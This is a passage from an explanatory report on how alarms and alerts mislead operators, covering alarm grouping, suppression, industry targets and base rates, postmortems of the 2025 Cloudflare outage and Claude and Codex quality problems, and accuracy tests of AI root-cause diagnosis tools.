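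Operators may not follow the ranking of alarms. Stanton describes experiments by Moray and Rotenberg in which people managing a simulated process preferred to deal with faults one at a time, and did not act on a second fault while they were busy with the first. A serious alarm that arrives late may therefore have to wait, even if its colour marks it as serious. Interrupting people for every new alarm would make them lose their place in their current task, so Stanton suggests showing that another problem is waiting and interrupting only when it needs immediate action.

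### Grouping alarms and marking the first

One fault often sets off several alarms. In VanCamp's example, a pump that stops unexpectedly sets off alarms for the pump, low flow and low pressure at the outlet. Replacing these with a single alarm for the pump would spare the operator two alarms about side effects. The FAA also allows manufacturers to combine alerts that follow from one failure into a single higher-level alert.

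Engineers can search alarm records for signals that tend to occur together. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which two alarms would have been enough to cover a three-day flood of alarms. It also cites a method based on fault trees, which are diagrams of how one failure leads to another, that cut the number of alarms on helicopter flights by 80%. Fewer alarms do not necessarily mean better diagnoses, because the remaining alarms may still point to the wrong fault.

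On the 737 MAX, a single message about the bad sensor would have saved the crews some time working out its side effects. But unless it also mentioned the stabilizer, they would have learned what caused the alerts without learning that the stabilizer was about to make them crash.

Groups based on past records can also mislead, because alarms that usually share a cause may not share one in a given incident. The software will then offer the familiar explanation, much as an experienced operator would. An AI-generated summary of the alarms can make the same mistake.

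Another method, which engineers call first-out, marks the first alarm in a sequence, because later alarms are often consequences of it. It would have suited Helios 522, where the horn sounded before the equipment-cooling lights came on. A marker reading "cabin altitude" would have pointed to the more serious problem and suggested that the cooling fault was a side effect.

A first-out marker, which shows which alarm went off first, would have been much less useful at Three Mile Island. It would presumably have pointed to the pumps whose failure started the sequence, not to the relief valve that stuck open seconds later. The order of alarms also depends on where engineers set the thresholds and how quickly the sensors react. A slow leak may begin an hour before a brief power dip and still set off its alarm second.

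Even a correct record of the order in which alarms came on can be lost. On some panels, a new alarm flashes until the operator accepts it, and then stays lit. Stanton notes that once the flashing stops, there may be nothing to show when the alarm came on or which others came before it. A list keeps the order, a diagram of the plant shows where each problem is, and a fixed panel of lights lets operators recognise patterns. Designers could combine most of these benefits by showing the time of each alarm on all three.

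### When suppression hides the fault

Suppression hides an alarm from the operator while the condition that triggered it is still present. The system may suppress an alarm automatically, or an operator may "shelve" it for a limited time. The FAA recommends blocking an alert when responding to it would be dangerous, when the crew does not need the information, or when the alert is only a consequence of another failure.

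The last of these is the most likely to hide a second fault. Suppose the software suppresses the low-pressure alarm whenever VanCamp's pump stops, because a stopped pump explains low pressure. If the pipe has also burst, the software has hidden what may be the clearest sign of it. The reactor crews who faced a ruptured tube and a seal leak at the same time made a similar error when they attributed all the missing water to the leak.

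A better rule would suppress the alarm only while the pressure stayed within the range a stopped pump could produce, and only for as long as a normal shutdown takes. If the pressure fell further, the alarm would sound. The diagnostic program that found the ruptured tube worked on this principle. Such rules take more work to write than a simple on-off link between two alarms, and engineers have to know the size of each effect as well as its direction.

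The FAA wants manufacturers to document analyses and tests showing that delayed or blocked alerts do not reduce safety. Crews also need a way to silence a faulty alert. Under the FAA rule, pilots must not be able to do this by accident or out of habit, and they must see a clear sign that the alert is off. Pulling a circuit breaker is not acceptable as the main method. The Norwegian crew who silenced their 737's horn in 2001 did it by pulling a circuit breaker, and lost a true warning as a result.

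Process plants face the same problem on longer timescales. VanCamp notes that suppressing an alarm that has been on for days removes it from the list but leaves the condition in place. The site's figures still improve, so a manager who judges the alarm system by them may reward suppressing alarms rather than fixing their causes. Herdt and colleagues also cite studies in which operators who could change alarm thresholds sometimes missed more events.

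### Standards and numerical targets

Three documents guide alarm management in process plants. The International Society of Automation (ISA) issued the US standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009, updated it as *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), and has since begun a third revision. The international standard is IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, now in its second edition (2022). The third document is EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems*, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, first published in 1999 and now in its fourth edition (2024).

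The two standards treat alarm management as a continuing cycle. A site writes down its principles, decides which alarms it needs, justifies and ranks each one, monitors how the system performs, and controls any changes. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) warns that a well-designed system may perform badly in operation, and that a good one can deteriorate as sensors and conditions change. The IEC standard has sections on displaying shelved and suppressed alarms and on detecting unauthorised suppression.

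ISA defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. Signals that need no response should therefore appear somewhere else. This removes a lot of clutter, but these signals may still be useful for diagnosis, so operators should be able to find them easily.

The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compiles numerical targets from the 2016 ISA standard, IEC 62682 and the 2013 edition of the EEMUA guide.

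| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of new alarms | About 1 every 10 minutes | More than 2 every 10 minutes |
| Highest number in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that stay on for a long time, such as 24 hours | Under 5 (ISA and IEC) or under 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
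| Mix of priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | No figure |

An alarm flood is a period with more alarms than an operator can manage. By the usual definition, it begins when more than 10 alarms arrive in 10 minutes and ends when the rate drops below 5 in 10 minutes. Limiting floods to 1% of the time still allows just over seven hours of flood in a 30-day month, and those hours are likely to include the emergencies.

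Alarm floods can far exceed the target. Operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion in July 1994, or 25 a minute, and missed a vessel that was filling with liquid, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Even if only 5% of the alarms had been high priority, the operators would have had about 14 to deal with, more than one a minute. Ranking alarms makes a flood easier to handle, but it does not reduce the flood to a single obvious problem.

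An average alarm rate can hide periods when alarms come too often. VanCamp describes a plant that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, just under the site's action limit of 18, although a chart of the same data showed long stretches when the rate was unacceptable.

The targets are based mostly on the experience of companies that helped write the documents. VanCamp, a voting member of the ISA committee, says the targets need more research on human performance. The IChemE Safety Centre says they suit large process plants with central control rooms and that other industries should adjust them. For example, a software engineer on call overnight could not reasonably be expected to answer an alert every 10 minutes.

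These numbers don't measure whether an alarm leads anyone to the right fault. In the invented hospital, the system produced only one alert all morning, so it would have met every target for alarm rates. On Helios 522, the trouble came from a few signals. The targets are much more relevant to the flood of alarms at Three Mile Island.

The US flight-crew rule sets no limit on the number of alerts, but FAA guidance comes closer to testing whether pilots can diagnose a failure. Under that guidance, manufacturers should test alerts separately and in combination, with pilots of varied backgrounds, and check that each alert leads to the correct procedure. Boeing's simulator test of MCAS did not combine alerts.

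Good design also has limits. HSE's *Control systems* uses the same one-in-ten failure rate for operators as AIChE. A company that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may be able to claim a rate of one in a hundred, but no lower.

### Why most alarms for a rare fault are false

Even an accurate alarm can produce mostly false alerts when the fault is rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 hours contain a serious fault, and the alarm sounds in 95% of those hours and in 1% of the others.

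| | Serious fault | No serious fault | Total hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm sounds | 9.5 | 99.9 | 109.4 |
| Alarm is silent | 0.5 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.6 |
| Total hours | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

In 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months, the alarm sounds in about 109 hours, and only 9.5 of those (about 9%) contain the fault. Operators would hear more than ten false alarms for every real one, even though the total is only about two alarms a week, far below the limits in the standards.

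Making the alarm sensitive enough to catch every fault would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to about 49%, because nearly all the false alarms come from the very large number of normal hours.

A designer could also require two sensors to agree before an alarm sounds. If both were as good as the original and their errors were independent, the alarm would sound in about 9 of the fault hours and 1 of the normal ones, so 90% of alarms would be real. But the number of missed faults would nearly double, from 0.5 to about 1. Independence is also hard to achieve when the sensors share a power supply or a data feed, because a fault in the shared part could cause errors in both.

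A 9% chance of a serious fault may still justify a drastic response. With the invented costs used earlier for the hospital, withdrawing the model was worthwhile once the chance of corrupt data exceeded about 2%. Ignoring the alarm because it is usually false would therefore be a serious mistake, though an understandable one after ten false alarms. A quick check that separates real alarms from false ones is best placed next to the alarm.

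Silence, by contrast, is very reassuring in this example, because only about one silent hour in 20,000 contains the fault. But it is reassuring only about the fault that the alarm was designed to detect. The invented hospital had no alarm for a change of units, so the engineer could learn nothing about lactate from the silence.

A false alarm gives operators a reason to respond less readily to the next alarm, whereas a missed fault gives them a reason to check the readings even when no alarm has sounded. Operators usually discover a false alarm within minutes, but they may not learn of a missed fault until it has done harm, if at all. They could therefore keep trusting the system to catch faults for longer than they should.

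Calculation alone cannot show how people respond to alarms, so we need evidence. The FAA warns that frequent false and nuisance alerts increase workload, reduce pilots' confidence and may lead them to ignore a real alert, but it gives no measurements. Stanton reports that operators sometimes accepted an alarm just to stop the noise, and that in busy periods they might press the "accept" key repeatedly without reading the messages. In his own studies, the reason operators gave most often for missing an alarm was that there were too many. These reports are believable because they come from observations and recollections of real work, but they cannot show how much the response would improve if false alarms fell by half.

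### What comparisons of displays have measured

Herdt and colleagues tested a way to make nuisance alarms less intrusive. They reasoned that an alarm adds little if the operator already expects it, so they used an eye tracker to guess when the operator did. Twenty-four engineering students watched videos of a simulated plant and tried to predict which reading was about to set off an alarm. At the same time, they had to keep the water in a tank between 20% and 60% full.

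A normal alarm turned the reading yellow and played a chime. In three experimental versions, the computer instead showed only a yellow outline if the student had looked at the reading at least twice between four seconds and one second before the alarm. The reading also had to be close to its limit in one version, fluctuating a good deal in another, and on course to cross the limit in the third. Every student did six trials with each version and six with the normal alarm.

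The quieter alarms did not significantly improve control of the tank (p = 0.26), but students rated them as more usable than the normal alarm (p = 0.02 for the three versions together). The researchers had planned for a somewhat larger effect than they observed, so the study does not rule out a modest benefit. The computer also made the alarm quieter in only about three out of ten trials where it could have, which left little opportunity for an improvement to show.

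The trial did not test diagnosis. Each video contained one alarm, and the students did not have to work out its cause or whether a more serious fault lay behind it. Older experiments that Stanton cites found that people performed better with text and graphics together than with either alone, but he does not distinguish faster responses from more accurate diagnoses. An operator may well prefer a display and act faster with it, yet still diagnose the wrong fault.

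Using eye movements as evidence of understanding could make a misleading alert worse. The students were more likely to have predicted an alarm when the computer made it quieter, but even then they often hadn't. The residents in Staal and colleagues' study looked at the details that pointed to the right diagnosis and still accepted the wrong one. An operator at Three Mile Island who looked twice at the temperature of the hot pipe and blamed the old leak would have met the eye tracker's test for awareness, and the computer might then have silenced the alarm.

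## How have misleading alerts delayed the repair of AI systems?

Several companies have published accounts, called postmortems, of how their engineers pursued the wrong fault, or missed one for weeks, while an AI service was failing. Postmortems are the nearest thing the industry has to accident investigations, but the company whose system failed writes them and chooses what to include. Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025), a commentary by a specialist in software incidents, notes that companies tend to publish little because every detail invites criticism. Companies also have little reason to write up a fault that engineers diagnosed quickly and correctly. Postmortems usually explain well what broke and when, but they rarely record what each engineer believed at the time, so readers have to infer most of the engineers' reasoning from their actions.

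### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model relies on a list of features, or traits that help distinguish bots from people. Every five minutes, Cloudflare rebuilt this list as a file and sent it to every machine on its network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bots.

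In a report published on the day of the outage, Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that built the file did not specify which database to read. After the change it found a second set of the same columns and listed features more than once. The traffic software had set aside memory for 200 features and normally used about 60, so the limit looked generous. The new file exceeded it, and the software crashed instead of rejecting the file. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, but 60 features would have to more than triple to pass 200, and the report does not explain the gap.)

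The crashes were intermittent at first because engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. Every five minutes, the network might receive a good file and recover, or a bad one and fail again. Eventually every part of the cluster was producing bad files, and the errors became continuous.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
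| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors on customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:32 to 13:05 | Engineers investigate Workers KV, a data storage service |
| 13:05 | Workers KV and Access, a login service, bypass the current traffic software, and errors fall |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the bot-detection file is the trigger and work on restoring an old version |
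| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files and finish testing an old one |
| 14:30 | The old file goes out worldwide and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

The start time is uncertain because Cloudflare's report gives 11:28 in its timeline but 11:20 in its text. ThousandEyes (2025), which measures internet services from outside, saw failures from about 11:30, which favours the later time. Depending on the start time, the automated test took three or 11 minutes to detect the fault. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing similar outages, gives the duration as about two hours and ten minutes, although either start time makes it just over three hours.

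The symptoms suggested an attack, because internal faults do not usually clear up and return every few minutes, whereas an attacker can stop and start at will. Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large attacks known as Aisuru, and engineers worried in the incident chat that this was another. Then the company's status page, where customers look for news of outages, also went down. Another provider hosted it independently of Cloudflare's network, so an internal fault should not have affected it. An attack on both would have explained the failures, but the status page had failed by coincidence. Surfing Complexity considers the engineers' inference reasonable.

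The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, concludes that the team wasted time looking for an attack. That is probably true, but Cloudflare does not say how much time, and it writes more about Workers KV in its timeline. Workers KV, where many Cloudflare products store data, slowed down and returned errors because its own requests passed through the crashing traffic software. To engineers, it looked like the source of the other products' problems. They tried redirecting traffic and limiting accounts, which would be sensible for an overloaded service, but Cloudflare does not say that either measure helped.

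The bypass at 13:05 helped, although engineers had apparently not yet settled on the cause. It moved Workers KV and Access onto an older version of the traffic software, and errors fell in the products that depended on them. The older version had the same fault, but with milder effects. Engineers could see without the right diagnosis that fewer products would fail if fewer depended on the crashing software.

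The cycle of failure and recovery could also make a useless action look effective. If half of the database cluster had been updated, any action an engineer took during a failure would have had an even chance of being followed by a good file within five minutes. IsDown's *Outage in Cloudflare* (2025), an archive of status messages, includes one from 12:21 in which Cloudflare told customers that services were recovering. The first action that Cloudflare credits with reducing errors came 44 minutes later, so the recovery may well have been a good file arriving by chance.

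Some customers were still on the older software and saw no errors when the bot detector failed. It gave all their traffic a score of zero, which marked every visitor as a likely bot. Customers with rules to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real people. These blocks could not appear on the chart of server errors that Cloudflare used to show the course of the outage, because the software was blocking visitors as its rules required.

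The outage also produced symptoms that pointed away from the bot detector. Response times rose because debugging tools used up processor time attaching extra information to each crash. At 14:40, ten minutes after the repair, a backlog of login attempts again made it hard for customers to log in to Cloudflare's control panel. Engineers fixed this by adding capacity, but it could easily have looked like the original fault returning.

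Cloudflare does not say what evidence led engineers to the bot-detection file. The crash message showed what kind of programming call had failed, but not the file or the limit. The errors may have stopped fluctuating by then, which would have removed one of the main reasons to suspect an attack.

Engineers took up to 129 of the 182 minutes between the first errors and the main repair to become confident of the trigger. They spent the remaining 53 minutes preparing, testing and distributing the old file. In *Code Orange*, Cloudflare admits that its own security controls kept staff from tools they needed, and that some internal systems depended on the network that had failed. An instant diagnosis would have shortened the outage considerably but would not have ended it immediately.

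Some customers also responded by temporarily routing their traffic around Cloudflare. This was a good way to restore a website, but Krebs on Security (2025) reports that security experts were concerned it may have exposed those sites to attacks that Cloudflare normally blocks.

Entropic Thoughts' *Questions for Cloudflare* objects that the company's report and proposed fixes include many ways to control the system but few ways to find out what it is doing. Cloudflare's later work only partly addresses this. The company now releases most configuration changes gradually while monitoring their effects, and its software keeps the previous file if it cannot read a new one. With these protections, a similar mistake should do little damage even if nobody diagnoses it quickly.

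### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

Cloudflare's tests detected a problem within minutes, but Anthropic learned mainly from users that the quality of its Claude models' answers had begun to decline in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Start | Requests or models affected | Main repair |
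| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
| A wrong setting made very unlikely words likely | 25 August | Three models, share not published | 2 September |
| A compiler fault could drop the most likely word | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5 and probably others, share not published | 4 and 12 September |

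Early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed requests sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped, but engineers did not immediately connect them with the change. Two other faults had appeared a few days earlier, so the change was not the only possible recent cause, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms.

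The reports also contradicted one another. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages were then likely to go to the same server. One user could therefore get a run of bad answers while a colleague noticed nothing.

Anthropic says its evaluations, which are standard sets of test questions, did not detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The small share of affected requests must have made the damage even harder to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude normally gets 80% of test questions right but only 60% on the wrong kind of server. If 0.8% of requests are misdirected, the overall score falls by 0.16 percentage points. Detecting such a small drop reliably would take nearly a million questions before the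 fault and as many after it. If 16% of requests were misdirected, about 2,600 questions before and 2,600 after would be enough. If engineers suspected the server type and compared the two kinds of server directly, they would need only about 80 questions on each.

That comparison would take little work, but engineers would first have to think of it. Anthropic also did not run its quality tests continuously on the systems that served customers, where the routing error was. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

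The compiler fault is a clear case of masking. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, and the surrounding software picks from the most likely ones. In December 2024 engineers found that this software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. By August 2025 they had traced the problem to two parts of the calculation that rounded numbers differently, and so could rank different tokens as most probable. They corrected the rounding and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary.

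The software also had a second fault, in the approximate method it used to save time when finding the most likely tokens. For some combinations of settings, the method returned completely wrong results. The workaround had been hiding this fault too. The engineers had diagnosed the rounding problem correctly, but by acting on that diagnosis they exposed customers to a fault that nobody knew about. The new symptoms could change with the operations that ran before or after, and even with whether debugging tools were switched on, so an engineer might make the fault disappear by investigating it.

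Specific complaints from users helped engineers tell the faults apart. The wrong setting sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, which is hard to mistake for normal variation in quality, and Anthropic reversed it after eight days. The routing error only made answers worse, and it lasted 30 days before the main repair. The comparison is rough because the investigation had only just begun when the strange characters appeared.

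### Claude Code in spring 2026

A second set of complaints, this time about Claude Code, began in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces them to three changes, which also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK. Anthropic immediately confirmed that the models and the servers running them were sound. This ruled out the kind of fault behind the 2025 problems, but not a fault in the software around the model.

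Anthropic made the first change on 4 March, after users reported that the tool sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. It lowered the default level of reasoning from high to medium, which in its tests had made waits much shorter and intelligence slightly lower. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent. The company first made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April and called the March change the wrong trade-off. As in the invented hospital, response times improved while outputs got worse, although here the engineers had expected outputs to get slightly worse.

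The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save time and money by deleting Claude's old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted the reasoning again at every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

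Other users complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, because each deletion made the system reprocess text it would otherwise have stored. Someone sorting the complaints could easily have sent those about forgetfulness to one team and those about usage limits to another. Until 7 April, the lower reasoning setting could also plausibly explain any complaint about quality, and it did explain some of them. Anthropic does not say whether this delayed the search for the second fault.

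Two unrelated experiments then made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal systems. The other changed how the tool displayed its reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers could test the version that customers used and see nothing wrong. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April.

The third change, made six days later, was an instruction for the model to keep its messages short. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. When engineers later removed instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop in performance. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

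Users had some of the best evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited to editing first. Anthropic says users who sent specific, reproducible examples made the repairs possible. Some users were still angry, and told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that the company's earlier responses had left them feeling "gaslit".

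### Complaints that the charts did not explain

OpenAI had a similar problem with Codex, its programming agent. Complaints grew after the company released a new model for it in September 2025, but staff saw nothing unusual in their own use or in the main product measurements. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team assigned a group of engineers to think of possible causes and test them one at a time. They also removed more than 60 optional settings from the software to make faults easier to find.

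The team found several small problems and no large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Long sessions lost accuracy each time the software summarised the conversation to make room. A bug that could make the model switch languages in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also complained that tasks took too long, although the team's charts showed response times improving. In some sessions the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, so each reply could arrive promptly even though the whole task took too long.

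The search had missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer Fitch's own account, describes a security change released on 1 October 2025 that altered the settings passed to programs that Codex started. Fitch notes that the fault produced no obvious error messages and appeared only in released versions on certain computers. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, more than three months after the release and ten weeks after OpenAI published its findings. Testing one hypothesis at a time helps a team avoid settling on its first idea, but the team can still miss a cause that nobody has suggested.

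### A real fault at a supplier

On 21 February 2026, an AI service that summarises software errors failed on between 80% and 90% of requests from European customers of Sentry, a company that sells monitoring tools. The service depended on a Google model that was having trouble in several European regions. An engineer could have stopped investigating at that point and waited for Google to recover.

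In *Seer fixes Seer*, Dubey explains why that would have been the wrong response. Sentry had paid for reserved capacity in one region and was using about 12% of it. To avoid slow replies, its software stopped using any region that produced six errors in a short time, however many requests had succeeded. Google's intermittent fault caused enough errors to exclude the reserved region. The traffic moved to regions that could not handle it, and within minutes the software had excluded those too.

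Most calls to the reserved region were still succeeding during Google's incident, which would be unexpected if Google's fault explained all the failures. This evidence and an engineer's knowledge of the reserved capacity led to the repair. Sentry stopped its software from excluding that region, and failures returned to normal within minutes. Dubey does not say whether anyone had first blamed Google alone, so the alert may not have misled anyone for long.

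### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

First-hand accounts of misdiagnosis in hospital or energy AI are scarce, but US investigators have described a case in transport. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the assistant replied "No". The car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, without a collision.

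The alert was not misleading, because the car had sent the assistant the right question. But another vehicle had just driven past the bus, which may have suggested that it was safe to pass. Six vehicles passed the bus in all. The NTSB has not established why the assistant gave the wrong answer. Waymo had already recalled its vehicles in December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). A software repair alone could not have prevented this error if the car would still accept the assistant's wrong answer.

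### What differs from a cockpit or a reactor

One bad answer from a language model is weak evidence of a fault, because a model that is working properly can answer the same question differently each time. Reactor operators, by contrast, can compare the pressure of the cooling water with a written limit. Anthropic gave normal variation in feedback as a reason it was slow to respond in both 2025 and 2026.

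AI systems also often fail without triggering an alert. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 public incidents. In 19 of them (53%), no monitoring alert had sounded and someone discovered the failure through a complaint, an audit or a manual review. That figure is only a rough guide, because the incidents came largely from court documents, regulators and the press, one author labelled them all, and a second person checked only 20. The collection also includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which was not an AI system, and it omits failures that nobody has discovered.

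*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger sample, drawn from Microsoft's internal records. It compares incidents in the company's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024.

| Measure | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents that people reported before a monitor did | 38.3% | 13.7% |
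| False alarms among incidents that monitors reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to bring an incident under control, in the study's own units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

AI incidents took about 70% longer to bring under control than other incidents. Many of the AI services were new, and nearly half were still in development or preview, so some of the gap may have closed since. The study did not count wrong diagnoses. Its nearest measure is how often an incident went to the wrong team or needed another one, which leaves out misdiagnoses by the right team. This happened to 14.3% of the AI incidents that people reported and about 9% of those that monitors reported, since a monitor's alert usually names the failing service.

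Chen and colleagues also found that one symptom could have many causes. Gibberish from a model, for example, might come from a worn-out processor, a wrong setting, a programming error or a customer's misuse. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports that leading AI services had 51 days of major disruption in the first three months of 2026, compared with six in the same months a year earlier. These figures come from users' reports, and users can tell even less about a fault than a service's own engineers can, because a failed request looks the same to them whether the fault is in the app, the login system or a data centre.

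The systems AI operators have to understand also keep changing. Boeing's ambiguous horn stayed the same for decades, so pilots could at least learn its two meanings. Cloudflare releases software several times a day, and in one week of 2026 it began more than 50 deployments of a single system. A recent change is often the best clue to a fault, but at that rate, a team that notices a decline after three weeks has about 150 changes to consider in that system alone. OpenAI's engineers reviewed more than 100 changes to one component of Codex and found only a harmless difference in spacing.

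Software teams have an advantage over pilots and reactor crews because they can often undo a change. A rollback, which restores an earlier version known to work, can end the harm before anyone understands the cause. At Microsoft, rollbacks resolved 15.2% of the serious AI incidents that Chen and colleagues examined, and improvised fixes for the symptoms resolved another 22.4%. Programming errors caused 21.5% of these incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by correcting code.

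A rollback can also hide a fault again. When Anthropic withdrew its new token-selection code in September 2025, it presumably restored the old workaround, which had masked the compiler fault. By then engineers knew about the fault. They replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of speed, and began working with the compiler's developers on a permanent repair.

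## Does AI help operators to diagnose alarms, or mislead them further?

AI tools can often find the cause of a software failure within minutes, and in a recent test the best of them ranked the faulty component first in almost nine cases out of ten. They also make some of the same mistakes as people, such as attributing a failure to whatever produces the most errors. Whether they help an operator depends on how often they are wrong and whether the operator can tell. Most of the evidence about the tools comes from software, while research on the people who use them comes mostly from medicine.

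### A classifier that names the accident

A classifier picks one fault from a fixed list. Choi and Lee built one for nuclear reactor crews, who would otherwise work through diagnostic questions by hand. For 15 minutes after an automatic shutdown, it takes in 41 readings, such as pressures, temperatures and radiation levels. A neural network combines each new set of readings with information kept from earlier ones and gives each of nine accident types a percentage, totalling 100%. One of these types is a relief valve stuck open, as happened at Three Mile Island.

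The researchers trained the network on 1,397 simulated accidents and tested it on 453 others. They counted a diagnosis as correct only if the right accident had the largest share from 200 seconds until the end of the recording, and the network met this standard in all 453 cases. They then made one sensor at a time drift or stick at zero. Average accuracy fell to 83%, and to 60% when the faulty sensor was the one that measures radiation in the steam circuit, which crews also rely on to tell a ruptured tube from other leaks.

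The full system handles a bad sensor in four steps:

1. A second network scores how consistent each sensor's signal is, with a score of about 1 as normal.
2. If a score drops below 0.7, the program discards that sensor's reading.
3. It estimates the missing reading from the other sensors, which takes about nine seconds.
4. The first network makes its diagnosis from 40 real readings and one estimate.

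This restored accuracy to 100%, so the other 40 readings must have contained enough information, and the network had relied too heavily on one sensor. But the number of tests suggests that the researchers told the program which sensor had failed, and in earlier work finding a bad sensor took 140 seconds on average. They also used a simplified simulator, never broke two sensors at once and included no operator actions. A crew that had cut the emergency water, as at Three Mile Island, would have changed the readings the network depends on.

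The network also has no "none of these" option. It has to divide 100% among the nine accidents, so it would still label an unlisted fault, or two faults together, as one of the nine.

### A language model that reads the logs

Software can fail in too many ways for a fixed list to cover, so newer tools use language models. These tools read metrics (measurements over time), logs (messages that programs write as they run) and traces (records of a request passing from one service to another). Some tools first group alerts or repeated log messages. The model then proposes a cause, and in some tools it also picks a runbook (a written response procedure).

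Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, examined how several tools handled one failure that produced misleading alerts. In a demonstration online shop, the cart service returned errors, but the fault was in the inventory service, which had lost its connection to the programs that did its work. Requests no longer reached the inventory service, so it produced no errors of its own.

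One tool let the model write its own database queries. Using GPT-6 Luna, a mid-priced OpenAI model, it took 31 queries to get from the symptom to the cause:

1. It listed the available data.
2. It counted failed calls and found that cart was failing.
3. It searched the logs and found 1,291 lines in which inventory had refused cart's connections.
4. It checked inventory's traffic, which had dropped from about 1,450 requests a minute to none.
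5. It looked at inventory's own logs and its place in the system, then named inventory as the cause.

After the second step, the model had the answer the alerts suggested, which was wrong. It found the right one by investigating why cart was failing.

Three other methods failed on the same case. Flow-of-Action, a diagnosis agent, matches the incident to a written procedure. Its designers expected the alert to name the type of fault, but Bi and colleagues withheld the type because it would have given away the answer. The agent fell back on a generic procedure with no step for reading logs and wrongly identified cart as the cause. Another agent, mABC, followed requests through the shop and stopped at cart because it could trace only services that were still receiving calls. A statistical method called NSigma ranked measurements by how far they had risen, which put inventory's falling traffic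 372nd out of 373. It would have had the same trouble with the falling lactate values in the invented hospital.

Designers have a reason to fix the steps in advance. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) warns that a model without guidance may investigate differently each time, skip components or accept the first anomaly it finds. Bi and colleagues nevertheless got better results from tools that let the model choose its own steps. Averaged over three mid-tier models, these tools were right in 65% to 77% of cases, compared with 16% to 53% for agents with built-in procedures. They did not retest any agent with its fixed steps removed, so other differences may explain part of the gap. They suggest giving the model procedures as optional guidance. People also disagree about how strictly reactor crews should follow their procedures.

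### How accurate the tools are

Published scores vary widely, partly because the tests define a correct answer differently. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on 500 software failures. On average, the models named at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases, but they found the exact set of causes, which an engineer needs when two faults occur at once, in only 20.7%.

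Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), which covers 59 incidents, is stricter still about missed causes. A model that misses any cause scores zero for that attempt. If it finds them all, its score is the share of the components it named that were causes, so naming the only cause and one component that was not a cause earns 50%. A score of 56% therefore does not mean that a model solved 56% of the incidents. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes one of the incidents, in which seven alerts reported high error rates because someone had taken servers offline by mistake.

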